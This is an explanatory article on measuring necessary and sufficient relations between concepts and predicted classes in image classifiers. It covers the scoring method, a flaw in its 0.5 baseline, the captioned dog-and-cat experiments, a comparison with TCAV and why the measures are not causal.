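A single importance score can't distinguish between "every image classified as a doctor contains a lab coat" and "every image with a lab coat is classified as a doctor". *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) proposes four measures that distinguish such relations between a concept and a predicted class.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Necessary | whenever the network predicts T, C is present |
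| Sufficient | whenever C is present, the network predicts T |
| Negative necessary | whenever C is present, the network does not predict T |
| Negative sufficient | whenever C is absent, the network predicts T |

To detect the concept C, they copy the part of the network after the chosen layer and retrain the copy to recognise C. They then run both networks on a set of unlabelled inputs and plot the original's probability for T against the copy's probability for C. Each relation between C and T rules out one corner of the plot. For example, if C is necessary for T, no input should have a high probability for T and a low one for C.

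The score measures how empty that corner is. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, they calculate two fractions for the necessary relation:

- among inputs whose probability for T is above t, the fraction whose probability for C is above 1 − t
- among inputs whose probability for C is below 1 − t, the fraction whose probability for T is below t.

The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions, averaged over all thresholds. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili treat anything above 0.5 as evidence for the relation, because unrelated probabilities would score exactly 0.5 if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1. But real classifiers often give probabilities near 0 or 1, and then an unrelated concept can score above 0.5. For example, if a concept is present in 90 percent of the inputs and has nothing to do with a class predicted for half of them, the two fractions are 0.9 and 0.5, and the score is 0.64.

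The main experiment used a network trained on photographs of dogs and cats with the matching word written on each one. The caption "dog" scored 0.98 as a necessary condition for the class "dog". In a second network, trained with random captions, there was no clear relation between the caption and the class.

Despite the paper's title, the measures are not causal in themselves, because they are calculated without changing the input or the activations. Suppose a network recognises animals perfectly and ignores captions. If every dog in the sample has the caption "dog" and every cat has the caption "cat", the caption will score 1 as both necessary and sufficient. The copied network only has to be able to read the caption, and the calculation doesn't test whether the original network reads it.

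The result depends on the sample. One experiment used images with all four combinations of animal and caption, so half had the wrong word, which made it possible to tell whether the network followed the caption or the animal. The caption "cat" scored 0.96 as negative necessary for the class "dog", which means that the network rarely classified an image with that caption as a dog, even when it showed a dog. This is good evidence that the network followed the caption. The gradient method behind TCAV wrongly indicated that the caption "cat" raised the score for "dog" in every image.

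With such a sample, the measures work much like an intervention on the input, because the caption varies while the kind of animal stays the same. Suitable examples are hard to find, though, and researchers can't edit a brain scan to change the patient's employment status the way they can write the wrong word on a photograph. Rane and colleagues tried to find a sample in which employment status was unrelated to age, but failed because some age groups lacked a whole category, such as retired people among the youngest participants.
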